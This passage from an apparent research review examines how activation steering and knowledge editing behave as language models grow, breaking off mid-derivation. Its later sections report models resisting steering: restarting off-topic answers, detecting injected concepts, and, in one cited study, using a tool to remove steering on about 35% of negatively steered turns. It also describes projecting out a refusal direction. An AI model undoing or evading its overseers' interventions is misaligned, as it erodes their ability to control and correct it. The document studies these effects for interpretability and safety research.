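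The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that coherence and knowledge are different abilities. The coherence rating covers grammar and whether the text makes sense, but a fluent sentence can still contain a wrong fact. As models grow, the range of steering strengths that keeps text fluent could therefore widen while the range that keeps knowledge intact narrows. A more knowledgeable model can also lose more points on a test like MMLU, although this alone would not explain why the smaller model improved.

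That improvement is suspicious because steering a model toward neuroticism or power-seeking should not teach it more facts. The same paper also reports that steering Llama 3 8B at a strength of 1 made it worse at predicting its own normal answers for almost every behaviour. One possibility is that vectors built from answer letters also affect how a model picks a letter in a multiple-choice test, and that this helped one model and hurt the other, but nobody has checked this. The test also used only MMLU's 285 development questions, so the smaller model's gain amounts to about ten questions at most. The larger model's loss is roughly twice that and harder to attribute to chance.

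Hao and colleagues discuss the table only as evidence that vectors from more examples do less damage. They don't explain why the larger model lost more, and they report MMLU results at only one steering strength. Testing a range of strengths would show whether the larger model's MMLU score starts to fall before steering changes its behaviour much. If it does, the model has little or no usable range.

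### Choosing a range and testing it

The range thus depends on which losses count. Raj makes that choice explicit by setting a limit on lost ability before looking for the best strength. He calls the result a behaviour–capability frontier, meaning the largest change in behaviour that a model allows for a given loss of ability. His procedure has four steps:

1. Build the CAA vectors from one set of questions, and choose the layer with a second set, looking only at behaviour.
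2. At that layer, try nine strengths from −2 to 2. At each one, measure the change in accuracy on three tests: MMLU, a science test and a test of common sense.
3. Rule out any strength that might cost too much. Of those that remain, keep the one with the largest effect on behaviour.
4. Fix the layer and strength, and test them on new questions for both behaviour and ability. If they fail, the researcher may not choose again.

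The third step uses a cautious rule. For each test $k$, Raj takes the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, $\Delta A_k$, and requires the worst of the three to stay within the allowed loss $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_k\; \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \ge -\varepsilon$$

He applied this to four models, seven behaviours and both directions of steering, which makes 56 cases.

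| Allowed loss | Cases where some steering was allowed | Cases that passed on new questions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The effect on behaviour carried over almost exactly, with an average gain of 0.125 on the questions Raj used to choose the strength and 0.124 on new ones. Most failures came from the ability tests. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 cases still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the allowed loss of ability. Raj notes that the strictest limit is sensitive to random variation, so some of those failures may not reflect real damage. Still, a usable range measured and reported on the same questions will usually look wider than it is, and most of the earlier size comparisons were not checked on new questions.

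Vectors of the same length in random directions had almost no effect on the behaviours (an average gain of 0.001), so the gains did not come from vector length alone.

Staying within the limit on three tests did not protect other abilities. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems fell by about 10 points on average, though with only 64 problems, most individual declines were within the margin of error. The multiple-choice results did not always carry over to free text. Steering toward refusal slightly lowered the refusal rating of written answers, from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4.

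Under Raj's rule, a strength of 2 would be outside the usable range of Llama 3 70B, even with a 5-point limit, if the model's unsteered MMLU score was above about 60%. The same strength might be acceptable in Llama 3 8B. The coherence ratings give the opposite order. Raj tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so his results show how to measure a usable range but not how it changes with size.

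### What to plot

The three views make different predictions about the two ends of the range, if researchers measure both in relative strength.

| View | Weakest push that works | Strongest push the model tolerates | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models have cleaner directions | Falls with size | Rises or stays the same | Widens |
| Larger models resist | Rises with size | Stays about the same | Narrows, and may disappear |
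| The trend comes from measurement | No trend | No trend | Changes only in raw units |

The Llama 3 result doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. Both ends of the usable range moved up in raw units. This could mean that nothing changed, or that the larger model both needs and tolerates stronger steering, depending on the vectors' lengths relative to the residual streams.

A decisive experiment would test many behaviours on at least five sizes of model from each of several families, and plot the results against relative strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sweeps relative strength from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which may be too coarse. In Wu and colleagues' example of steering a story toward Paris, the text was fluent at 0.2 and broken at 0.35, and the only step between them would be 0.3. Points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, starting at around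 0.02, would show both ends of the range better.

The sweep also has to include high enough strengths. In *Look Before You Steer*, most features at a late layer of Gemma 2 9B needed strengths above the highest one tested, and a study that stopped there could wrongly conclude that these features can't be steered.

For each model, the experiment would plot the change in behaviour, the loss on several ability tests and the coherence of free text against relative strength. The weakest useful strength is the one at which the behaviour first changes by a set amount. To find the strongest tolerable one, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the largest strength at which another model still judges the output coherent. The researchers repeated the search with several judges, since the result can depend on the judge. The same search would work with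 a limit on lost accuracy, as in Raj's procedure.

A second plot would put model size on the horizontal axis and draw one line for the weakest useful steering strength and another for the strongest tolerable one, so that the gap between them is the usable range. Lines that spread apart would support the view that larger models are easier to steer, and lines that converge would support the view that they resist steering. Flat lines would suggest that the reported trends came from how steering was measured.

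Such an experiment would need a lot of computing time, but Fan and colleagues found a way to reduce it. They trained a classifier to predict from the first few words of an answer whether steering will succeed, and used it to decide which strengths to try in full. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as much text.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues measured all of this or tested models larger than about 70 billion parameters, so the usable range of steering strength in frontier models is unknown.

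## Whether wider models have cleaner directions or more duplicate ones

A larger model usually has a wider residual stream, which leaves room for both cleaner directions and duplicate ones. How much room depends on how closely the model packs the concepts it represents.

### More features than dimensions

A *feature* is a property of the text that a model represents, such as being in French or naming a city. A residual stream with 1,536 numbers has room for only 1,536 directions at right angles to each other, and text has many more properties than that. A model can represent the extra ones if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in a tiny network that compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then reconstructs the list:

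$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Multiplying this out gives the network's estimate of feature $i$ before the ReLU:

$$x_i\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j) + b_i$$

The sum is the *interference*. Every other active feature adds an error in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with feature $i$'s. If only a few features are active at once, the errors are small and a negative $b_i$ can cancel most of them. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), such networks pack more features into the same dimensions, in nearly perpendicular directions, as each feature becomes rarer.

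Something similar happens in real models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports three neurons in a Pythia model that each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

Two random directions tend to overlap less in a wider model. In a model of width $d$, a vector of length 1 has a component along each of $d$ perpendicular axes. The squares of these components add up to 1, so the average square is $1/d$, and a random direction overlaps with any other by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The table gives this overlap for two models, using the widths listed in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026).

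| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,536 | 5,120 |
| Typical overlap between random directions | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Most directions that can all overlap by only about this much | 1.2 million | 13 million |

The last row comes from a geometric limit that *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) applies to language models. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d(d+1)/2$ directions can have the same overlap between every pair, and with that many directions the overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

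The wider model has about half the overlap between directions and 11 times as many places for a direction. Suppose it has five copies of a refusal direction, each overlapping with everything else by 0.014. Adding any one of them would disturb unrelated concepts about half as much as the same addition in the smaller model. But projecting one out would shorten the other four by only about 0.01%, so the model would probably still refuse. The wider model would then be easier to steer by adding a vector but harder to change by removing one.

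Real overlaps may be much less even than random ones. In one of the toy networks, five features shared three dimensions by splitting into a group of three on a plane and a pair on a line, with no interference between the groups. If large models arrange some concepts this way, a steering vector could leave nearly all other concepts unchanged but badly disturb two or three close neighbours, which an average overlap would not show.

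### Whether extra width reduces overlap

Extra width makes directions cleaner only if the number of features active at once grows more slowly than the width. When 100 unrelated features are active, their interference partly cancels and adds up to about $\sqrt{100/d}$ of one feature's strength, where $d$ is the model's width. This is 0.26 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.14 in the 14-billion one. If the larger model had 333 active features, its interference would also be 0.26.

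Liu and colleagues trained toy networks under weak and strong superposition. Under weak superposition, only the most frequent features have a direction, and the network's errors come from the features without one. Extra width adds directions for rarer features but doesn't make the existing ones cleaner, because they were already clean. Under strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the errors come from overlap between directions, which extra width reduces. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase in between, where directions overlap and some features are still missing.

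Liu and colleagues examined four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, to find out which regime real models are in. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as its direction. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$, as strong superposition predicts.

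This result agrees with the cleaner truth directions in the larger Llama 2 models, but random directions would also give $1/d$, so it does not show that training separates tokens better than chance. It also may not extend to concepts. A vocabulary has a fixed size, usually the same across a model family, so extra width can't go to additional tokens, but the number of concepts has no such limit and a larger model may represent many more of them.

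Results from Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models have cleaner directions, at least sometimes. They tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters on over 100 features, using probes that could read only a few neurons. On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons. Programming languages and facts about people followed this pattern, while parts of speech and compound words barely changed. Other features seem to split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, and a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. A steering vector for the broad concept would then be an average of several narrower directions.

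### Overlap between stored facts

Overlap also matters for knowledge editing. ROME and its successors treat an MLP's weight matrix as a lookup table, in which a *key* vector for a subject, such as the Space Needle, retrieves a *value* with information about it. An edit changes the value for one key. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, showed that it also changes what every overlapping key retrieves. The share of an edit to fact $i$ that spills over to fact $j$ is

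$$p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i}$$

where $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the two keys, and $C$ records how the model's keys vary. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ evens out the directions, so that heavily used ones do not dominate. When $p$ is 0 the edit leaves fact $j$ alone, and when it is 1 the edit changes fact $j$ as much as fact $i$. The spillover accumulates with every edit, which Hu and colleagues give as the reason that models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits.

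They calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models, the largest of which was Llama 2 13B. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the values clustered more tightly around zero as models grew. This supports the view that larger models have cleaner directions, with some exceptions:

- Some pairs overlapped almost completely at every size. In the first layer of GPT-J, $p$ was 1.00 for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same to the other.
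- Llama 2 models had more overlap than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so differences between families can outweigh size.
- Later layers had more overlap than earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues concluded the reverse, that the first quarter of a model's layers uses the most superposition, although they inferred this from the neurons' weights and not from the overlap between facts.

Hu and colleagues summarized the trend with kurtosis, which measures how sharply peaked and long-tailed a distribution is but doesn't directly measure the size of a typical overlap. They found the near-right angles only after the $C^{-1}$ correction. In the uncorrected activations of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the facts showed no tendency toward right angles. CAA adds its vector to uncorrected activations, so these results are less relevant to steering than to editing.

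### Removing a behaviour and inducing one

The redundancy argument is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose $k$ parts of a model can each produce a behaviour alone, and an edit disables each part with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The behaviour survives unless the edit disables all of them:

$$P(\text{survives}) = 1 - 0.9^{k}$$

Suppose a researcher instead wants to induce the behaviour, using a vector that activates each part with probability 0.9. Only one of the $k$ parts has to respond, so the vector succeeds with probability $1 - 0.1^{k}$.

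| Parts that can produce the behaviour | Behaviour survives removal | Vector induces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 99% |
| 5 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% |

Duplicate directions make a behaviour harder to remove and, if anything, easier to induce. So evidence that larger models are harder to change by removing directions doesn't show that they are harder to steer by adding them.

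The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. If one edit tends to disable all the copies or none, survival stays near 10% however many there are. A wide model has room for nearly perpendicular copies, which would fail more independently, at least when a researcher projects out one direction at a time.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports that distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact, and that a model recalls the fact as long as one set is active. Each set may also help store other facts. Disabling every set would erase the shared fact, but disabling each one could damage a different group of other facts, so the total damage could grow with the number of sets.

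Redundancy can make it harder to induce a new behaviour that has to replace an old one, as in the caracara test. Steering a model toward a false fact therefore partly involves removing the true one.

Ali and colleagues could steer Llama 2 away from refusal more easily than toward it, and the same reasoning explains why this does not contradict the redundancy argument. They subtracted a vector, which pushes the model toward complying without their having to disable every part that produces refusals.

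### Evidence of redundancy by size

The clearest numbers come from the same Pythia experiments, in which Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active almost only on French text and set them to zero. Removing one such neuron raised the error on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons (524,000 against 12,000), and the increase in error was 40 times smaller. Other neurons in the larger model may duplicate the French one, or each French neuron may contribute less. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it removed only one neuron at a time.

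If the neurons are duplicates, steering any one of them should be enough to produce the behaviour, but if each contributes only part of it, a researcher has to steer many together. Wu and colleagues found evidence for the second case when they tried to induce concepts. Setting the single neuron most selective for a concept to a high value degraded the output without producing the concept, whereas adding a direction made up of many neurons did produce it.

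In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied larger units called *circuits*. A circuit is the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that can do a task when the rest of the model receives misleading input. They searched for sets that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on four simple tasks, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

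For this name task, the circuits' algorithms were broadly the same in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. Nearly all the models were equally good at the tasks, so the extra components did not improve performance.

These bigger circuits are consistent with larger models being more redundant, but they don't prove it. The search looked for the smallest sufficient set of components, so it would tend to leave out a true spare, and the extra components it included probably each do part of the task. Training provides better evidence that parts are replaceable. In the 160-million-parameter model, the main head that predicts the next item in a sequence lost this role late in training, and a head in the last layer took it over while performance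 stayed stable. This happened over many training steps, so it doesn't show that the second head could have taken over immediately.

At 70 billion parameters, a behaviour can still depend on only a few components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traced how DeepMind's Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and identified a small group of heads and MLPs that produce the output. The explanation of what these heads do held only partly with randomized answer labels. CAA studies often build their vectors from the same kind of question, so the vectors may steer one of the less redundant behaviours.

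### Compensation without copies

When researchers remove a component, the rest of the model often partly compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed one attention layer at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious reason for backups to form. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found compensation when removing single attention heads in many later layers of several models, although the amount varied from head to head.

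A model can compensate for the loss of a component without having a spare copy of it. Some later MLP layers normally cancel part of what earlier components add, so removing an earlier component leaves them less to cancel. The output then changes less than expected, as it would if there were a spare copy, even though nothing else in the model could have produced the behaviour alone.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two effects in Pythia 410M by removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left to reduce, so this second kind of compensation runs out. According to the paper's title, compression also hurts more as language models scale, the opposite of the effect expected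 from simple redundancy. One possible reason is that compression usually alters many weights at once and could damage the copies together.

### Counting directions

Researchers can also look for redundancy by counting the directions that control one behaviour. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, report that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family appeared to support more independent directions for refusal, and suggest greater width as a plausible reason.

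In general, though, several directions that work need not be several mechanisms. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a proof for small pushes, where the rest of the model responds approximately linearly. Let $J$ be the matrix that turns a small change in the activations into a change in the output. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

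$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv \quad \text{for every number } \beta$$

and infinitely many different vectors steer the model in the same way. For example, suppose the later layers respond only to the first of two numbers. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) would then have identical effects, although their overlap is only 0.32. Setting the first number to zero would disable both, which shows that they rely on one mechanism.

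The search method can also make directions look more separate than they are. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports several directions for truth in a Qwen 2.5 model, most of which overlap with the usual mean-difference direction by only a few billionths. Random directions at the width of Qwen 2.5 7B would overlap by about 0.017, so the search probably forced these to be perpendicular. A better test would remove one direction and check whether adding the others still steers the model. If the others still work in a 14-billion-parameter model but not in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the larger model has more genuine duplicates.

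### Growth in depth

These arguments rely on models getting wider. Liu and colleagues expect growth beyond about 70 billion parameters to come mainly from added layers. Llama 3 is an exception, since its 405-billion-parameter model is about 1.6 times as deep as the 70-billion one but also twice as wide, and the added width would lower the chance overlap from 0.011 to 0.008. In a family that grew only in depth, the geometry would give no reason to expect cleaner directions, while each new layer could hold another copy. Behaviours would then become harder to remove as models grew, but no easier to induce. Most of the direct evidence on redundancy by size comes from models with less than 15 billion parameters, so it can't show whether this has happened in the frontier models of 2026.

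## Models that correct themselves while being steered

Some language models correct themselves while being steered. They write a few sentences about the concept the steering vector is pushing, break off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and return to the question while the researcher is still adding the vector. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports a substantial rate of this *steering resistance* in only the largest of five models, which has 70 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore be starting to undo steering by themselves, but even that rate is low, and the comparison between sizes is weak.

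### Pushing an answer off topic

The researchers asked 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet or solve a quadratic equation, and steered the models toward unrelated concepts. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, the networks that break a model's activations into features. The procedure was as follows:

1. Pick a feature at random, leaving out the 100 that are most active in the model's normal answer to the question. Also leave out features with abstract labels, because models rarely treat abstract steering as a mistake.
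2. Find the strength at which the model's first attempts average about 30 points out of 100. Without steering, the models average 88 to 92.
3. Add the feature's direction at one layer, at every token the model generates.
4. Have another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divide the answer into attempts and score each one. A new attempt counts only if the model explicitly says it is starting again.

The second step steers each model at whatever strength makes its answers about equally bad. This reduces the effect of differences in residual stream norm, a common problem when comparing models of different sizes.

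In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a steering vector pushed it toward the topic of body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and tried again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second explanation still included an irrelevant law from optics, so the vector was still affecting the output.

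Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and about half of those restarts improved the score:

$$\underbrace{7.4\%}_{\text{answers with a restart}} \times \underbrace{51\%}_{\text{restarts that improve}} \approx \underbrace{3.8\%}_{\text{successful corrections}}$$

The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and corrected themselves successfully in less than 1%. Four other judge models also ranked Llama 3.3 70B highest. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers, so the steering caused them. Vectors built from random Wikipedia articles also produced successful corrections, in 3.6% of 278 answers, so the result does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

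Recovery seems to require a moderate steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues report that it peaked slightly below the calibrated strength, but they had only about 226 answers at each strength, so the peak rate of 1.0% is about two answers.

Prompting had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the 70-billion-parameter model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction, so it made the model try more often without making it better at recovering. The effect increased with model size, but the researchers caution that larger models may simply produce restart phrases more readily when asked.

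### Noticing the error and staying on topic

A steered model could restart its answer because it detects the steering vector or because the text it has already written is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by taking the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered, off-topic answer and giving them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, so off-topic text can trigger a restart without the model detecting a vector.

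About 95% of these unsteered corrections improved the answer. On the same questions with steering on, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections improved the answer. The test may exaggerate the difference in frequency, because it used only questions that had produced long off-topic passages, which excluded those where the steered model corrected itself early. This selection is less likely to explain the difference in success. Steering makes it harder for the model to give a good answer even after it has gone back to the question.

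The second control asks why the model stays on topic afterwards, given that the vector is still there. Language models tend to continue whatever they have just written, so a few on-topic sentences might be enough. The researchers took 447 successful corrections and compared three kinds of steered text:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Written with no on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuing an on-topic passage that the model wrote without steering | 30.4 |
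| Written by the model after its own correction | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, compared with about 46 for the model's own correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the recovery. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or from internal mechanisms that counteract the vector.

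The unexplained half is probably smaller than it looks, because the 447 episodes included only successful corrections, while the continuations in the middle row could succeed or fail. This difference in selection would produce a gap even if the model had no way to resist the vector.

### Switching off 26 features

To find which features contribute to restarts, the researchers paired each question with its own answer and then with an answer to a different question. The activity of 26 features differed between the two sets. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero instead gave a successful correction rate of 4.2%, so the reduction was specific to the 26 features.

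The features only partly track off-topic text. About half were more active on mismatched answers, yet switching off either that group or the rest reduced corrections. One feature's automatically generated label describes the acknowledgments sections of academic papers. Three quarters of the restarts remained when the features were switched off, possibly because of redundancy or because the search missed the features that matter most.

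The researchers repeated the test on 20 new questions. They report that switching off features reduced successful corrections by 30% to 45%, but that range is for the two groups of features separately. Switching off all 26 features together lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a drop of about 24%. With roughly 240 answers in each condition, the number of successful corrections fell from about 12 to about 9.

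### How much of the difference comes from size

The models differed in more than size, including where the researchers steered them.

| Model | Layer steered | Position in the model | Layers above it | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 62% | 10 | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 59% | 13 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 62% | 16 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 48% | 24 | under 1% |
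| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 41% | 47 | 3.8% |

The 70-billion-parameter model was steered at the earliest relative depth and had by far the most layers left to respond. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 33 because it gave clearer examples of recovery than layer 50, where Goodfire had trained the autoencoder. They suspect that steering earlier leaves more computation to correct the disturbance. If so, some of the difference between models comes from the choice of layer, and steering the 8-billion-parameter model 40% of the way up might have produced more corrections. But they also tried two layers in Gemma 2 27B and kept the one with more corrections, and the correction rate was still below 1%.

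Within Gemma 2, a 13-fold increase in size did not lead to a substantial rate of self-correction. The only other comparison within a family is between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from different releases. Self-correction could appear above some threshold between 27 and 70 billion parameters, or it could result from how Meta trained one model. The researchers say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

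When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on invented examples of self-correction, it restarted more often as the share of these examples grew, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. They did not steer the model during training, though doing so might have taught it to recover better.

Smaller models may also return to the question without announcing it, and the main count leaves this out. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but when a person checked 40 of its ratings, the answers it had scored 8 or more out of 10 got an average of 3.3 from the person. The researchers therefore did not use this judge to compare the models.

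Even at 70 billion parameters, more than 96% of steered answers contain no successful correction. Resistance at this rate would hardly affect the results of a researcher who averages over many steered answers. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* treats the result as an early warning, because Llama 3.3 70B was released in December 2024 and is well behind the frontier, and calls for tests on larger models. Nobody appears to have published such a test with the same design.

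The result may also carry over poorly to the behaviours people most want to steer. A sudden passage about body positions is clearly off topic in an answer about probability, whereas a slightly more honest or cautious answer still addresses the question. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering toward honesty or harmful content for future work.

### Detecting an injected concept

Other experiments test whether a model can detect a steering vector before its own output reveals it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. He built a vector for each of 50 words by taking the activation for that word and subtracting the average activation for other words. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought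 before mentioning the word, named the concept, and stayed coherent.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way up. None of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without a vector. The vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

When Lindsey injected the vector at a later layer, the model sometimes reported it only after using the word. With the vector for "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word where it made no sense, and then took back the denial. This resembles the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B, which the model's own text seems to trigger. Warning the model also affected detection. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 gave answers that suggested detection in 2 of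 50 trials.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, performed best, but among the other seven production models, success was not strongly related to capability. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, so the study cannot show whether success changes with parameter count.

Detecting a vector is also different from resisting it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and name the right concept mainly because the vector pushes them to talk about it. Models named the right concept much less often when the researchers stopped adding the vector at the end of the prompt. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. So a correct report is partly evidence that the steering worked.

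### Whether detection improves with size

Lederman and Mahowald tested two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that claimed a detection or named the right concept, at each model's best layer for that measure.

| Model | Claimed to detect an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 |

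The model with more parameters detected less often, although Qwen3-235B uses only some of its parameters for each token and the two models were trained differently. Some of these detections come from a tendency to say yes to strange questions. In 29% of trials at one setting, the steered Qwen model also said it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection is genuine at some layers, because the detection rate there is higher than the rate of yes answers to any of the control questions.

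A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model. It lists layers 70, 84, 90 and 100 as the layers tested, while Lederman and Mahowald found that detection was highest at layer 30 and lowest at layer 70. The difference in layers could explain much of the disagreement, especially if the post counted only trials in which the model named the right concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model did so in 0.7% of trials at layer 80, which would predict about 3 successes in 400.

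Training can change detection far more than these differences between models do, even when the number of parameters stays the same. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to features just above the steered layer that respond to the vector and suppress later features that produce a default "no". The same study found that the base version, which had not been trained as an assistant, claimed detection about 40% of the time with or without a vector. In OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, reliable detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Projecting out the refusal direction from the instruction-tuned Gemma model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

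Prompting can greatly change how often a model reports being steered. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that a concept had been injected into its activations, even though the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Adding a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

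Smaller models need a different test. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that a steering vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for "yes" by the same amount whether they asked about an injected thought or asked if humans can breathe underwater. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports the same problem in that model. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* re-examines Lindsey's result in open models and questions whether it shows introspection.

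Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by injecting a vector into one of five sentences and asking the model which one it was. At the best layer and strength, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters chose correctly in at most 20% of trials, no better than guessing, while the 3-billion model did so in about 65% and the 8-billion model in about 88%. This is the clearest sign that larger models detect injected vectors better, though all three models are small.

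The trend depends on how the test is set up. In a version with ten sentences, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models both reached 100% at their best setting. Averaged over all settings, they scored 14.4% and 16.8%, where guessing gives 10%. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average from 9.6% to 60.6%, compared with 28.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model after the same training.

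Two informal studies also give conflicting results on the effect of size. *Introspection at scale* reports that detection improves as Qwen 2.5 grows from 3 to 32 billion parameters, after allowing for differences in training, but it used only four concepts. *Same size, different mind* reports no trend with size and a clear difference between two 32-billion-parameter models with different fine-tuning.

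A model that detects steering could also remove it if given a tool to do so. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes giving OLMo 2 32B such a tool. The model used it on about 35% of turns when steered toward negative valence (roughly, unpleasantness), compared with 4% to 5% for positive valence and about 7% for random directions. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show a trend with size, but the 35% rate suggests that models with tools may resist steering more than counts of verbal restarts would show.

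## Whether a single edited fact takes in a larger model

The rest of a model's computation can counteract a steering vector, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes returned to the question while the vector was still being applied. Rewriting a fact in the weights might avoid this problem, because the model would then recall the new answer. It might also fail in larger models if they store a fact in several places and an edit changes only one of them.

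Researchers change a model's answer about a fact in three main ways. They calculate a small change to a weight matrix, train a second network to produce the change, or leave the weights alone and state the new fact in the prompt. Model size affects each method differently.

### A new value for one key

ROME, the editor that Meng and colleagues built, changes the value that one subject's key retrieves from the second weight matrix, $W$, of an MLP. Retrieving a value means multiplying $W$ by the key. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME works on one middle layer:

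1. Find the key. Put 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", record the vector that reaches the matrix at the subject's last token, and average the results. This is $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Search for a layer output $v_*$ that makes the model as a whole answer "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
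3. Change the matrix so that the key returns the new value, while disturbing other stored values as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

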